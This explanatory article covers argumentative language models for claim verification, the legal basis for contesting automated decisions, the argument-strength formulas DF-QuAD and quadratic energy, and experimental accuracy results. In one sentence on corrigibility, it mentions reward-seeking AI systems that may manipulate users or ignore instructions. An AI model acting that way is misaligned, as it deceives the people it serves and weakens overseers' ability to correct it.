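# Argumentative large language models and contestable AI decisions

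## What is a contestable decision, and why ask a language model for one?

In an argumentative large language model (ArgLLM), a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one, and a fixed formula then computes a verdict from the scores. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method so that users could inspect decisions and correct any mistakes they found. European data protection law already gave people a right to contest some automated decisions, and researchers who design such systems had spent years asking what that right would require in practice.

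One of the paper's examples is the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain". Given only the claim, a language model answered "False". When prompted to reason first, it appealed to "available historical records" and again answered "False". Suppose a historian reads this and has a Spanish index of prohibited books that lists Kepler. She can tell the model it is wrong, rephrase the question, or paste in the page. The model may change its answer or repeat it. It may also give the new answer today and the old one tomorrow, because language models pick their words partly at random. As Freedman and colleagues put it, users can try to contest an answer by prompting, but nothing guarantees that the attempt will have the intended effect.

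Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a stated claim is true or false. Freedman and colleagues work with two forms of it. In one, the system receives only the claim, as with Kepler. In the other, it also receives context that it must take as true, such as the description of a medical problem. The answer is binary in both, even for claims that don't divide neatly into true and false. One of their examples is "It is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough."

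The passage about historical records is a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. It reads like an explanation, but whether it is one is still disputed, because nothing in the way a model generates text ensures that the answer follows from the steps. In this literature, an explanation is information about why a system produced a particular output (a local explanation) or how it produces its outputs in general (a global explanation).

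Contestability requires more than that. A decision is contestable if people can challenge it and have it changed when the challenge is sound. Soundness is important with chatbots because a model that reversed every answer a user complained about would be of little use to the historian. Someone with a forged index would get the same result.

### Explained, and still closed to challenge

An explanation can fall well short of making a decision contestable. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi et al., 2024) describes an imaginary lender with three rules. Anyone with a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, people in continuous employment get the loan, and everyone else is refused. An applicant with a job and a career break asks why she was turned down, and the system lists the features that weighed against her, with the career break at the top.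 It might also offer a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have produced a different result. In this case, she would have received the loan if she hadn't had a career break.

Both statements are accurate, but neither is much help to a woman who took the break as parental leave. She objects to the rule that counts parental leave against her, and neither statement shows her that rule. Even if she could see it, she would still need a person or system able to make an exception. Leofante and colleagues add that advice on how to get a different result leaves out the possibility that the decision was wrong, for instance because the lender held incorrect or incomplete data. People also get such explanations only once and cannot ask follow-up questions.

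According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), a person needs information to understand a decision, to judge whether it is worth contesting, and to have grounds for contesting it. Opacity prevents all three. Some systems are too complex to understand, and companies keep others hidden to protect trade secrets. The paper draws a comparison with human officials, who in high-stakes matters must often write down their reasons while they are deciding. This reduces the risk of an inaccurate account written afterwards. A chain of thought also comes before the answer, but that order doesn't guarantee that the answer is based on it.

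### What the law grants

Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the clearest legal source of the demand for contestable decisions. It covers significant decisions about a person that an organisation makes entirely by automated means, and the safeguards it requires include "at least the right [...] to contest the decision" (quoted by Leofante and colleagues). When the United Kingdom rewrote its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it kept the ability to contest a decision among the safeguards. Leofante and colleagues also cite two non-binding instruments that support contestability. Under the OECD's AI principles, people harmed by a system should receive plain information that lets them challenge the outcome, and the UK's framework for AI regulation includes contestability and redress among its principles.

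Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions, but no right to contest them. In the consolidated version of 27 July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the article covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. If such a decision has legal effects on someone, or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply where other Union law already provides the same explanation.

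Commentators disagree about how useful Article 86 is. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. This is BEUC's view of the right's purpose, and the text itself provides only for an explanation. AlgoSoc published an opinion piece arguing that the article will probably have limited practical effect, because it is overshadowed by the equivalent GDPR right and applies only to high-risk systems.

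It is hard to establish whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers in a manual that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable does not mention it. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's guide *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) also describes the general date as unchanged, with only individual obligations and certain categories of system postponed.

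As worded, the right in Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Under Article 111, which the Omnibus also revised, the Act applies to operators of most high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A loan applicant who invoked Article 86 today could rely on the general date, but the bank could reasonably object on either ground.

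None of these provisions would help the historian, because they protect people who are the subject of a decision, and a verdict on Kepler is not a decision about any living person. Freedman and colleagues treat claim verification as a kind of decision-making and suggest business, medical and legal uses for their method, but they tested it on claims adapted from question-answering datasets. The legal argument therefore supports the aim of ArgLLMs more than it supports applying their test results to a bank or a benefits office.

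### What designers have asked for

A right to contest leaves most practical questions open. Leofante and colleagues reviewed the research on these questions and sorted it by what people may contest, who contests it, and how. They searched a computer science bibliography for "contestable" and "contestability", kept peer-reviewed AI papers from 2014 onwards, and added further works that those papers cited. Such a search could easily miss legal scholarship that uses other words.

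The proposals differ most over what should be open to challenge. Almada's *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019) extends contestation to a system's design and training procedure, before any individual receives a decision. Lyons, Velloso and Miller's *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) and Henin and Le Métayer's *Beyond Explainability* (2022) both deal with a system's outputs and with the system as a whole. If the loan applicant may contest only the output, she can at best get her own loan, whereas a challenge to the design could remove the rule about career breaks.

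The most common answer in the review to who should contest a decision is the person it affects, who may know little about lending or software. Several authors doubt that this person can contest it alone. Lyons, Velloso and Miller consider group challenges modelled on class actions, and Alfrink and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), propose representatives who act on people's behalf. Henin and Le Métayer also allow professionals and regulators to contest decisions. Every approach in the review assumes a human challenger, but Leofante and colleagues see no reason for this restriction and allow one automated system to contest another.

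Most methods for making AI decisions contestable are organisational. Almada favours participatory design, which involves the people a system will affect in its development. Alfrink and colleagues also favour it in their 2023 study of camera cars, a speculative design exercise about contestable public AI. Their 2022 framework sets out practices for a system's whole life, including safeguards before launch, user feedback, quality assurance and third-party oversight. Technical proposals are less developed. Some authors would use operation logs and others explanations of the model, though Henin and Le Métayer judge explanations, as the field currently understands them, inadequate for the purpose. Leofante and colleagues conclude that computational forms of contestability are mostly missing from the literature.

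The evidence that any of this benefits people is also modest. The review cites user studies by Yurrita and colleagues (2023) in which contestability affected how fair people thought an AI system was. A complaints form that changed no decisions might have the same effect, so such studies can't show whether mistakes get corrected.

A decision can be reviewed without looking inside the model that made it. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, say that AI research has paid much less attention to the right to contest than to the right to an explanation. They call for methods designed to evaluate automated decision-making when somebody contests a particular decision, and propose combining established software engineering and rule-based approaches. Leofante and colleagues class this as a review after the fact, detached from explainability, that relies on modelling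 policies and norms. The approach is attractive for language models because their inner workings are so hard to read. A bank could check a refusal against its lending policy without knowing how the model arrived at it. A factual claim such as the one about Kepler has no policy to check against, so a reviewer would have to look at the evidence again.

### The Imperial group's requirements

Leofante and his twelve co-authors wrote as members of the Computational Logic and Argumentation group at Imperial College London. Francesca Toni leads the group and also heads a research centre for explainable AI at the college. The group's main funders are the European Research Council (ERC), through a project called ADIX, and J.P. Morgan and the Royal Academy of Engineering, through a scheme for research chairs and senior fellowships. The ArgLLM paper and *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*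 (2025) list the same funders in their acknowledgements. Imperial's list of project publications runs into 2026 and includes further work on contestability and a web application for ArgLLMs.

All six people who wrote the ArgLLM paper also co-wrote the position paper by Leofante and colleagues, which cites ArgLLMs as an example of what it recommends. The position paper's account of contestability is worth describing in detail, but because it is the group's own standard, meeting it is weaker evidence than meeting someone else's would be.

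The account starts with any model that turns inputs into decisions. For those decisions to be contestable, the system must be able to explain them, and the challenger must be able to give grounds for the challenge. In the loan case, the grounds might be evidence that the applicant's employer encouraged her to take the break for training. The system must also be capable of redress, meaning it can correct the faults that a successful challenge exposes. Here the lender might revise its first rule to allow exceptions for training or parental leave, which would help later applicants as well. Finally, the two sides need a way to interact, either in ordinary language or, if both are machines, in a formal language.

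How much explanation a challenge needs depends on its target. A person can object to the output without any explanation, although knowing the reason gives her more to say. To object to the reasoning in her case, she has to see that reasoning, and a list of influential features won't always reveal it. Leofante and colleagues point out that when a program classifies texts by sentiment or topic, an explanation may highlight the words that mattered without showing how the program got from those words to the label. An objection to the whole model needs a global explanation, which would let a regulator notice, for example, that the definition of continuous employment is too strict for everybody.

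The paper gives a working example of that last kind of challenge, a tool called FIND that Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni published in 2020. FIND shows users a cloud of words associated with each of several units inside a text classifier. Users switch off units that seem to respond to the wrong things, and further training then adjusts the classifier to work without them. FIND reduced bias in the classifiers, and the correction carried over to later texts.

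On this view, an explanation is more useful to a challenger if it is faithful and robust. A faithful explanation reflects the reasoning the model actually used. Without that, the applicant may end up refuting a reason that played no part in the decision. If explanations are robust, two people in nearly the same position do not receive very different ones.

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction from human overseers. Leofante and colleagues consider corrigibility narrower than contestability, because work on it focuses on systems that pursue a reward and may have incentives to manipulate their users or ignore instructions. The lender's three rules have no such incentives, but the applicant still can't get them changed.

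The historian's case falls well short of these standards. She can object to the output, and the chain of thought seems to let her object to the reasoning too. But if she shows that one of its sentences is false, no rule determines whether or how the answer should change.

### Why argumentation might fit

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents information as arguments and the relations between them. The ArgLLM paper uses a version called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or argument graph. The claim in question, called the root, is at the top of the graph. The arguments below it support or attack it, and may have supporters and attackers of their own. Each argument has a base score, which is a number for how strong it is on its own. A fixed rule then works up from the bottom of the graph, raising an argument's strength for support and lowering it for attack.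 The root's final strength decides the verdict.

For the claim about milk and coughs, Freedman and colleagues suggest a small graph with "it is a traditional remedy" as an argument in favour and the absence of confirming scientific studies as an argument against. A user who thinks tradition is a poor guide to medicine can lower the score of the supporting argument. A user who knows of a confirming study can add it as an attack on the opposing argument, which weakens that argument and so strengthens the claim. In both cases the user objects to a specific part of the graph, and the rule determines how the change affects the claim.

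Leofante and colleagues contend that argumentation is "ideally and uniquely suited" to cover everything on their list. For explanation, they point to methods that extract a tree of the dispute from an argument graph, or calculate how much each argument contributed to the result. For redress, researchers have studied how to revise and repair collections of arguments when something in them changes. For interaction, agents can use formal dialogues to persuade each other or share information. The same formalism can represent the challenger's grounds as further arguments in the dispute.

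The word "uniquely" is stronger than the paper's evidence supports. Each requirement draws on separate research, much of it done for other purposes, and the authors acknowledge that combining the pieces into complete contestable systems will take considerable engineering. They leave evidence for their claim to future work. They also grant that other formal techniques, such as mathematical verification of models, could support parts of contestability. Their case for redress depends on methods for revising arguments that apply to models that "can be abstracted argumentatively", a condition the lender's three rules easily meet.

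A large language model is a harder case because its knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, not as explicit arguments. ArgLLMs deal with this by computing the verdict from the graph instead of leaving it to the model. The model still writes the arguments and assigns their scores, but the historian can edit the graph.

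## How does an argumentative language model reach a verdict?

Before the historian can edit a graph, the system has to build and evaluate it. In Freedman and colleagues' method, the system writes the arguments, scores each one from 0 to 100%, and applies a formula called DF-QuAD to calculate the claim's final strength. It labels the claim true if that number is above 0.5 and false otherwise. Freedman and colleagues released the method as a preprint in May 2024 and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025.

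The verdict can differ from the answer the same language model gives to a direct question, because nobody gives the model the finished graph or prompts it to confirm the result.

### Writing the arguments

The depth of a graph is the number of layers below the claim. At depth 1, the model writes one supporter and one attacker, making three arguments including the claim. At depth 2, it also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two, bringing the total to seven.

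The prompt for writing arguments instructs the model to give "a single short argument" that supports or attacks the claim and refers to the claim's truthfulness, or to return "N/A" if it finds no valid and convincing argument. The prompt ends with an instruction to take a deep breath. Each argument can be up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for a few sentences.

Without the option to answer "N/A", the system would always produce one argument per side, which would make even absurd claims look disputed. But the prompt sets a very low bar, explaining "valid and convincing" as "there is a non-zero probability that the claim is true", a test that almost any claim passes. The version for attackers uses the same words, although an attacker is supposed to show that the claim is false.

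Freedman and colleagues don't explain what the system does after an "N/A". If it leaves the argument out, DF-QuAD treats that side as having no strength, and the other side goes unopposed. If it scores "N/A" like any other argument, the outcome depends on the score the model gives it.

An ArgLLM's tree holds reasons that bear on one claim and may conflict with each other, and a fixed rule settles any conflict. Some other prompting methods also arrange a model's output as a tree. In tree-of-thought prompting, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, each node holds a piece of a larger problem. Freedman and colleagues point out that a claim like "It is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough" doesn't break into pieces this way.

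In *ArgLLM-App*, Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) present a web version of the method that lets users build larger trees, with a choice of depth and up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument. They limit the depth to 2 to avoid overloading people, but a user checking the whole graph at the largest setting would still have to read 73 arguments, counting the claim.

### Scoring them

The scoring prompt casts the model as an analyst and gives it an argument and the statement directly above it in the graph. The model must rate its confidence that the argument makes a compelling case for or against that statement. It should consider both how well the argument supports or refutes the statement and whether the argument is accurate and truthful. Ratings run from 0% (definitely invalid) to 100% (definitely valid), and the prompt encourages moderate numbers when the model is unsure.

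One number therefore covers both truth and relevance. "It is a traditional remedy" may be true and still be a weak reason to drink milk, while a made-up clinical trial would be a strong reason if it were real. The model could give both arguments 30%, and a user couldn't tell from the score alone whether an argument was false or weak.

The prompt doesn't include the argument on the other side, so the model scores each argument without comparing the two. Two excellent opposing arguments might both get 90%, and two feeble ones might both get 10%. In either case, DF-QuAD leaves the claim at its base score, because it uses only the difference between the two sides' strengths. The final score therefore doesn't distinguish a claim with strong evidence on each side from one with almost none.

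The claim also needs a base score, and Freedman and colleagues test two ways of setting it. A neutral root starts at 0.5, so the arguments alone decide the verdict. An estimated root starts at the model's own confidence in the claim. The usual scoring prompt only works for an argument that supports or attacks another statement, so the model uses a separate prompt to rate its confidence that the claim is "correct, accurate and truthful".

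That separate prompt is almost identical to the prompt for one of the paper's baselines, in which the model's stated confidence decides the verdict without any arguments. An estimated root therefore puts the model's own confidence score at the top of the graph. The arguments can raise or lower that score, but nothing in the graph shows where it came from.

Earlier researchers scored arguments by comparing them in pairs or by having people rate them. Freedman and colleagues consider such data too expensive to collect, and they expect people to disagree too much about an argument's strength for human ratings to be a good standard. They prefer to judge the scores by whether the verdicts are correct. This is practical, but a correct verdict is weak evidence that any particular score is accurate. With a neutral root and a single layer, the verdict depends only on which of the two scores is higher,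 so both scores can be badly wrong and still give the right verdict.

Researchers have since studied the scoring method itself. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) describes the model's estimated confidence in its arguments as pivotal to claim verification, and compares direct questioning with three other ways of estimating it. Dejl and colleagues kept direct questioning in their web application and list other methods as future work.

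The wording of the prompts also affects accuracy. Freedman and colleagues wrote three versions each of the writing and scoring prompts and tested all nine combinations on two models, Mistral and Mixtral, with 200 claims from each of two datasets. One version came mostly from ChatGPT, another had the model play a debater or an analyst, and the third followed OPRO, a technique that uses language models to improve prompts. Accuracy varied widely across the combinations. They chose the OPRO prompt for writing and the analyst prompt for scoring. This pair averaged 67.5% with an estimated root, the highest of the nine combinations. With a neutral root it averaged 61.3%, and three other pairs did better. The prompts used in the main experiments therefore suit the estimated root somewhat better, at least on this small sample.

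### The graph in formal terms

Formally, an argument graph is a quadruple ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩. A is a finite set of arguments, R⁻ is the set of attack links, and R⁺ is the set of support links. Each link is an ordered pair (b, a), meaning that argument b attacks or supports argument a. No pair can be in both sets. The function τ gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, so a score of 85% from the model becomes 0.85.

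A gradual semantics is a function σ that gives every argument a final strength, also between 0 and 1. This strength depends on the argument's base score and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

Freedman and colleagues allow only graphs that form a tree. Every argument except the root has exactly one path to the root, and no path leads away from the root or back to its own starting point. Each argument can therefore support or attack only one other argument. A fact that undermines a supporting argument and strengthens an attacking one has to appear twice, with a separate score each time.

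The tree shape keeps the calculation simple. Arguments at the bottom, called leaves, have no attackers or supporters and keep their base scores. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* explains that graphs without loops need only one pass from the leaves to the root, and that the time this takes grows in proportion to the graph's size.

### DF-QuAD

In *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016), Rago, Toni and colleagues designed DF-QuAD to help people compare options in complicated decisions, including those in engineering design. It is older than ArgLLMs and was not designed for language models.

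The formula first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number and all its supporters into another. For arguments with final strengths v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

A side with no arguments has a combined strength of 0, and a side with one argument has the strength of that argument. Each further argument moves the combined strength part of the way from its current value to 1. For example, two attackers at 0.5 combine to 0.75, and three combine to 0.875.

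The formula then compares the two sides. Let v₀ be the argument's base score, v₊ the combined support, v₋ the combined attack, and d the size of the gap between v₊ and v₋. The argument's final strength is:

- v₀ + (1 − v₀) × d, if support is stronger
- v₀ − v₀ × d, if attack is stronger
- v₀, if the sides are equal

An argument's score moves from its base score towards 1 when the support for it is stronger than the attack, and towards 0 when the attack is stronger. The gap d between the two strengths is the fraction of the distance that the score moves.

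In an example from Rago and colleagues, designers must decide how to control the ventilation in a building, and one option is a central management system. One argument for this option is that it saves energy, and another is that elderly occupants need simple settings. Three arguments attack the point about elderly occupants, including one that the building is aimed at young professionals. Every argument has a base score of 0.5.

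The three attackers have a combined strength of 0.875, which reduces the strength of the argument about elderly occupants to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.0625. That argument and the one about energy support the central system with a combined strength of about 0.53. Since nothing attacks the central system directly, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.53, or about 0.77. The alternative, letting occupants control the ventilation themselves, has one supporter and one attacker of equal strength, so it stays at 0.5.

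The term "discontinuity-free" in DF-QuAD's name refers to a flaw in QuAD, the rule it replaced. QuAD, whose formula *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) sets out in full, gives an argument with both attackers and supporters the average of two results, one computed from the attackers alone and one from the supporters alone. An argument with a base score of 0.5 and one attacker of strength 1 has a final strength of 0. Adding a supporter with a strength of only 0.01 raises the final strength to about 0.25 under QuAD, but to 0.005 under DF-QuAD. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the jump may be appropriate in some settings, but a user who added a nearly worthless argument would probably not expect such a large effect.

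DF-QuAD does not detect repetition. If a model writes the same objection twice in different words and gives each version 0.7, they combine to 0.91. This can't happen within one side in the main experiments, where every argument has at most one supporter and one attacker, but it can happen in the web application. Freedman and colleagues mention that a system could set the number of arguments by checking how original each new one is.

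### The claim about Kepler

For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, Mixtral produced one supporting argument and one attacking argument. The supporting argument starts from the fact that his works were once controversial, and the model scored it 85%. The attacking argument starts from the lack of precise historical records and scored 70%, so support leads by 15 percentage points.

With a neutral root base score of 0.5, the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, and the system labels the claim true. Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that when the base score is 0.5, the final strength is always 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − attack).

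In the paper's illustration, however, the claim's final strength is 0.75. Freedman and colleagues don't state the root's base score, but readers can calculate it from the DF-QuAD formula. If r + (1 − r) × 0.15 = 0.75, then r is about 0.71. The example therefore seems to use an estimated root, with the model about 71% confident in the claim before it counted any arguments.

On that reading, the arguments didn't decide the verdict, because the base score of 0.71 was enough for "true" on its own and the arguments added only about four points. Oddly, the same illustration shows the answer "False" to the direct question, perhaps only because language models respond differently to differently worded questions. Still, a user who saw only the two arguments and the verdict would miss the base score, which contributed most to the result.

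The verdict can be hard to change when the model estimates the root claim's starting score. If the model starts with 90% confidence in the claim, the attacking argument has to score at least 45 percentage points higher than the supporting argument to make the verdict false. If the starting score is neutral, a one-point lead is enough.

The method also needs a rule for ties. Freedman and colleagues require a final strength above 0.5 for "true", so a neutral root claim with equally strong arguments for and against it is judged false. *MArgE* (2025), which describes a later system that combines arguments from several language models, gives the ArgLLM rule as 0.5 or above, under which the same claim would be judged true. Models that answer in round percentages could produce such ties fairly often. Freedman and colleagues say they did not tune or test the threshold.

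The final strength in DF-QuAD measures how far the arguments have moved a starting number. The illustration labels it "confidence", which can lead people to mistake 0.75 for a 75% chance that the claim is true, but DF-QuAD doesn't guarantee that three quarters of the claims with that strength will be true.

### Adding a second layer

A second layer of arguments can reverse a verdict. Suppose the claim about milk and coughs has a neutral root, and the model gives the traditional-remedy argument 0.8 and the lack of scientific studies 0.7. At depth 1 the claim ends at 0.55, so the verdict is true. The model then argues about each of those two arguments in a second layer. The scores and the second-layer arguments are invented for illustration.

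| Argument | Base score | Its attacker | Its supporter | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the claim: milk is a traditional remedy | 0.8 | 0.6: many traditional remedies don't work | 0.3: families wouldn't keep using a useless one | 0.56 |
| Against the claim: no studies confirm it | 0.7 | 0.2: few researchers have looked | 0.4: doctors don't recommend it | 0.76 |
| The claim itself | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

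The attack on the traditional-remedy argument is stronger than its support by 0.3, so the argument's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56. The support for the argument about studies is stronger than the attack on it by 0.2, so that argument's strength rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The attack on the claim is now stronger than its support by 0.76 − 0.56 = 0.2. The claim's strength therefore falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the system classifies it as false.

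A user can follow every step of this arithmetic with a pocket calculator, but can't use it to judge whether 0.6 is a fair score for the remark about traditional remedies. The verdict here depends on that score. If the model had given the remark 0.3, the traditional-remedy argument would have stayed at 0.8 and the claim would have ended at 0.52, which counts as true.

### Another formula, sometimes another verdict

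DF-QuAD is only one possible rule. Freedman and colleagues also tested the quadratic energy semantics, which Nico Potyka introduced in 2018. It adds up the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. The result is the argument's energy, E. The formula then converts the energy into an impact:

h(x) = x² / (1 + x²) if x is positive, and 0 otherwise

The final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀) × h(E) − v₀ × h(−E). As with DF-QuAD, support moves an argument from its base score towards 1 and attack moves it towards 0. The two rules differ in how they combine arguments and in how far a given difference between support and attack moves the result.

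*A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Potyka, 2018) compares an argument's strength to an object acted on by physical forces. Supporting arguments push the strength up, attacking arguments push it down, and a force like gravity pulls it back to its base score. The final strength is where these forces balance. Potyka developed the model partly for graphs with loops, where arguments affect each other in a circle and nobody has proved that the strengths always settle. ArgLLM trees have no loops, so the formula can calculate strengths from the bottom up.

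He also wanted to avoid a problem he calls saturation. Under DF-QuAD, a single attacker with strength 1 brings the combined attack to 1, so further attackers make no difference, whereas they still count under quadratic energy. The table shows the final strength of the claim under each rule.

| Case | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler, neutral root | 0.575 | 0.511 |
| Kepler, root at 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
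| Milk and coughs, two layers | 0.40 | 0.5003 |
| One supporter and three attackers, all at strength 1, neutral root | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The milk claim is judged false under DF-QuAD and barely true under quadratic energy, with the same arguments and scores. Squaring the energy makes small leads count very little, so the second layer hardly changes the two arguments above it. The traditional-remedy argument drops only to 0.73 and the argument about studies rises only to 0.71, which leaves support slightly ahead.

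With a neutral root and one layer, the two rules always give the same verdict, because under both the claim is judged true exactly when the supporter has the higher score. Freedman and colleagues report identical accuracy figures for the two rules in this setting. In the other settings the figures are close, with DF-QuAD slightly better overall.

Users of the web application can choose between these rules and a third, the Euler-based semantics. Potyka notes two drawbacks of the Euler-based semantics: arguments with a base score of 0 or 1 always keep that score, and attack and support don't have symmetrical effects. Newer work still uses DF-QuAD, including the main experiments of *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026). *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), on finding agreement between people in conflict, defines both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy.

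Each of these rules reflects a choice about how much an argument should count, and none is correct in the way a rule of arithmetic is. Someone who contests a verdict could reasonably object to that choice as well as to the arguments.

### Why a second run can give a different answer

Freedman and colleagues describe DF-QuAD as deterministic, meaning that the same graph with the same scores always gives the same result. This applies only to the calculation, but the models in their experiments run at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at this setting the same prompt can produce different text each time.

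The historian who submits the Kepler claim twice may therefore get two different graphs. The second might contain a better argument about Spanish censorship, or the same arguments with different scores. Suppose the scores are reversed, with 70% for the supporter and 85% for the attacker. With a neutral root, the claim's score falls to 0.425 and the verdict changes to false. With the root at 0.71, the score falls only to 0.60 and the verdict stays true, provided the model gives the claim the same initial estimate again.

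This still narrows down where the variation can come from, compared with a chain of thought. If two runs disagree, the historian can compare their graphs to find the argument or score that made the difference, though she can't tell from the graphs which run to believe.

A lower temperature would make the runs more alike but wouldn't make the scores more accurate. Freedman and colleagues plan to test how temperature affects performance. They also suggest sampling several outputs when scoring an argument, or reading the score from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

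## How accurate are the verdicts, and how much do the arguments add?

Two runs can produce different graphs, so the historian needs to know how often the verdicts are right. In most of Freedman and colleagues' tests, ArgLLMs came close to chain of thought in accuracy, provided the root started at the model's own confidence in the claim. When the root started at 0.5, so that only the arguments determined the verdict, accuracy usually fell. The figures suggest that the arguments added almost nothing to accuracy.

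### The main experiment

Freedman and colleagues made three sets of claims from existing question-and-answer tests. A language model turned each question and answer into a claim, and the researchers checked and corrected the results by hand. TruthfulClaim covers subjects on which people hold common misconceptions. StrategyClaim requires a model to work out a strategy for reaching the answer. The MedClaim claims come from medical board examinations and include context. The main experiment used 500 claims from each set, half true and half false, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

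Seven models judged all three sets: Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. A larger model, GPT-4o, judged only MedClaim. The versions used came out between December 2023 and August 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

The researchers compared four versions of the ArgLLM with three simpler methods. For the first simpler method, they asked the model whether the claim was true. For the second, they had the model reason step by step, then used a separate prompt to draw the final answer from its reasoning. For the third, they asked the model for its confidence in the claim and counted anything above 50% as "true". The table gives the results for GPT-4o and the averages over all 22 combinations of model and dataset, calculated from the published figures.

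| Method | GPT-4o on MedClaim | Average of 22 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Chain of thought | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, no arguments | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Estimated root, depth 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Estimated root, depth 2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Neutral root, depth 1 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Neutral root, depth 2 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain of thought. This fairly describes the averages for the estimated root, but chain of thought did better than the estimated root at depth 1 in 17 of the 22 combinations. It led by more than three percentage points in seven of them, and by ten with GPT-3.5 Turbo on MedClaim. The estimated root did better in four combinations, three of them on TruthfulClaim.

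Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. An accuracy of 0.7 measured on 500 claims has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise, though, because every method judged the same claims.

Freedman and colleagues also argue that the main benefit of their method is that people can see what produced a verdict and challenge it, which accuracy doesn't measure. Someone who needs to correct mistakes might reasonably accept a two-point loss in accuracy for that ability. Whether it is worth the loss depends partly on how much of the verdict comes from the arguments.

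### Taking the arguments away

The stated-confidence method uses the same cut-off as an estimated root and almost the same prompt, but no arguments. Subtracting its accuracy from the estimated root's therefore gives a rough measure of how much the arguments add.

At depth 1, the average difference in accuracy over the 22 combinations is 0.003, or about 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy was higher with the arguments in ten combinations, lower in six and the same in six. At depth 2, where the model writes six arguments instead of two, the average difference is −0.004. The extra layer gives users more to inspect, but it didn't make the verdicts more accurate with an estimated root.

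An average change in accuracy near zero could mean that the arguments changed almost no verdicts, or that they corrected some wrong verdicts and made a similar number of right ones wrong. Accuracy figures can't distinguish between these cases. Randomness in the models' outputs also adds noise to the comparison.

The clearest gains at depth 1 were four points for Mixtral and three for Mistral, both on TruthfulClaim. Freedman and colleagues had chosen their prompts using these two models and other claims from TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim. For these models on those two datasets, the arguments added a little over two points on average. Across the other 18 combinations of model and dataset, the average effect was about −0.001.

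This pattern may mean that the method helps only under the conditions it was tuned for. However, the gain for Mistral and Mixtral didn't come simply from fitting the prompts to particular claims, because the claims in the main experiment were new to those models too. Prompts chosen separately for Llama or GPT-4o might have produced similar gains, but the experiment didn't test that.

### When the arguments decide alone

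With a neutral root at depth 1, ArgLLMs were less accurate than stated confidence in 20 of the 22 combinations. The average gap across all 22 was 5.4 points, and adding a second layer reduced it by about one point.

The loss was greatest for models that did better on direct questions. Gemma 7B scored between 0.52 and 0.65 on direct questions, and relying on arguments changed its scores by no more than a point. GPT-4o mini fell from 0.77 to 0.66 on StrategyClaim and from 0.74 to 0.62 on MedClaim. GPT-4o fell by 11 points on MedClaim. GPT-4o could tell true claims from false ones fairly well when asked directly, but much of that ability was lost when the verdict depended on the scores it gave to separate arguments.

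On MedClaim, Mistral, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 scored 0.50 or 0.51 with a neutral root at depth 1, which is no better than guessing. Their accuracy was already low when they were asked directly, with none scoring above 0.55. A user would still see a supporting argument, an attacking argument and two percentages, with no warning that the verdicts were close to random.

Anyone who builds an ArgLLM therefore faces a trade-off. With a neutral root, the verdict depends entirely on the arguments but is usually less accurate. An estimated root keeps most of the accuracy, but much of it comes from a confidence figure that the model doesn't explain, so users can learn less from the graph about the reasons for a verdict.

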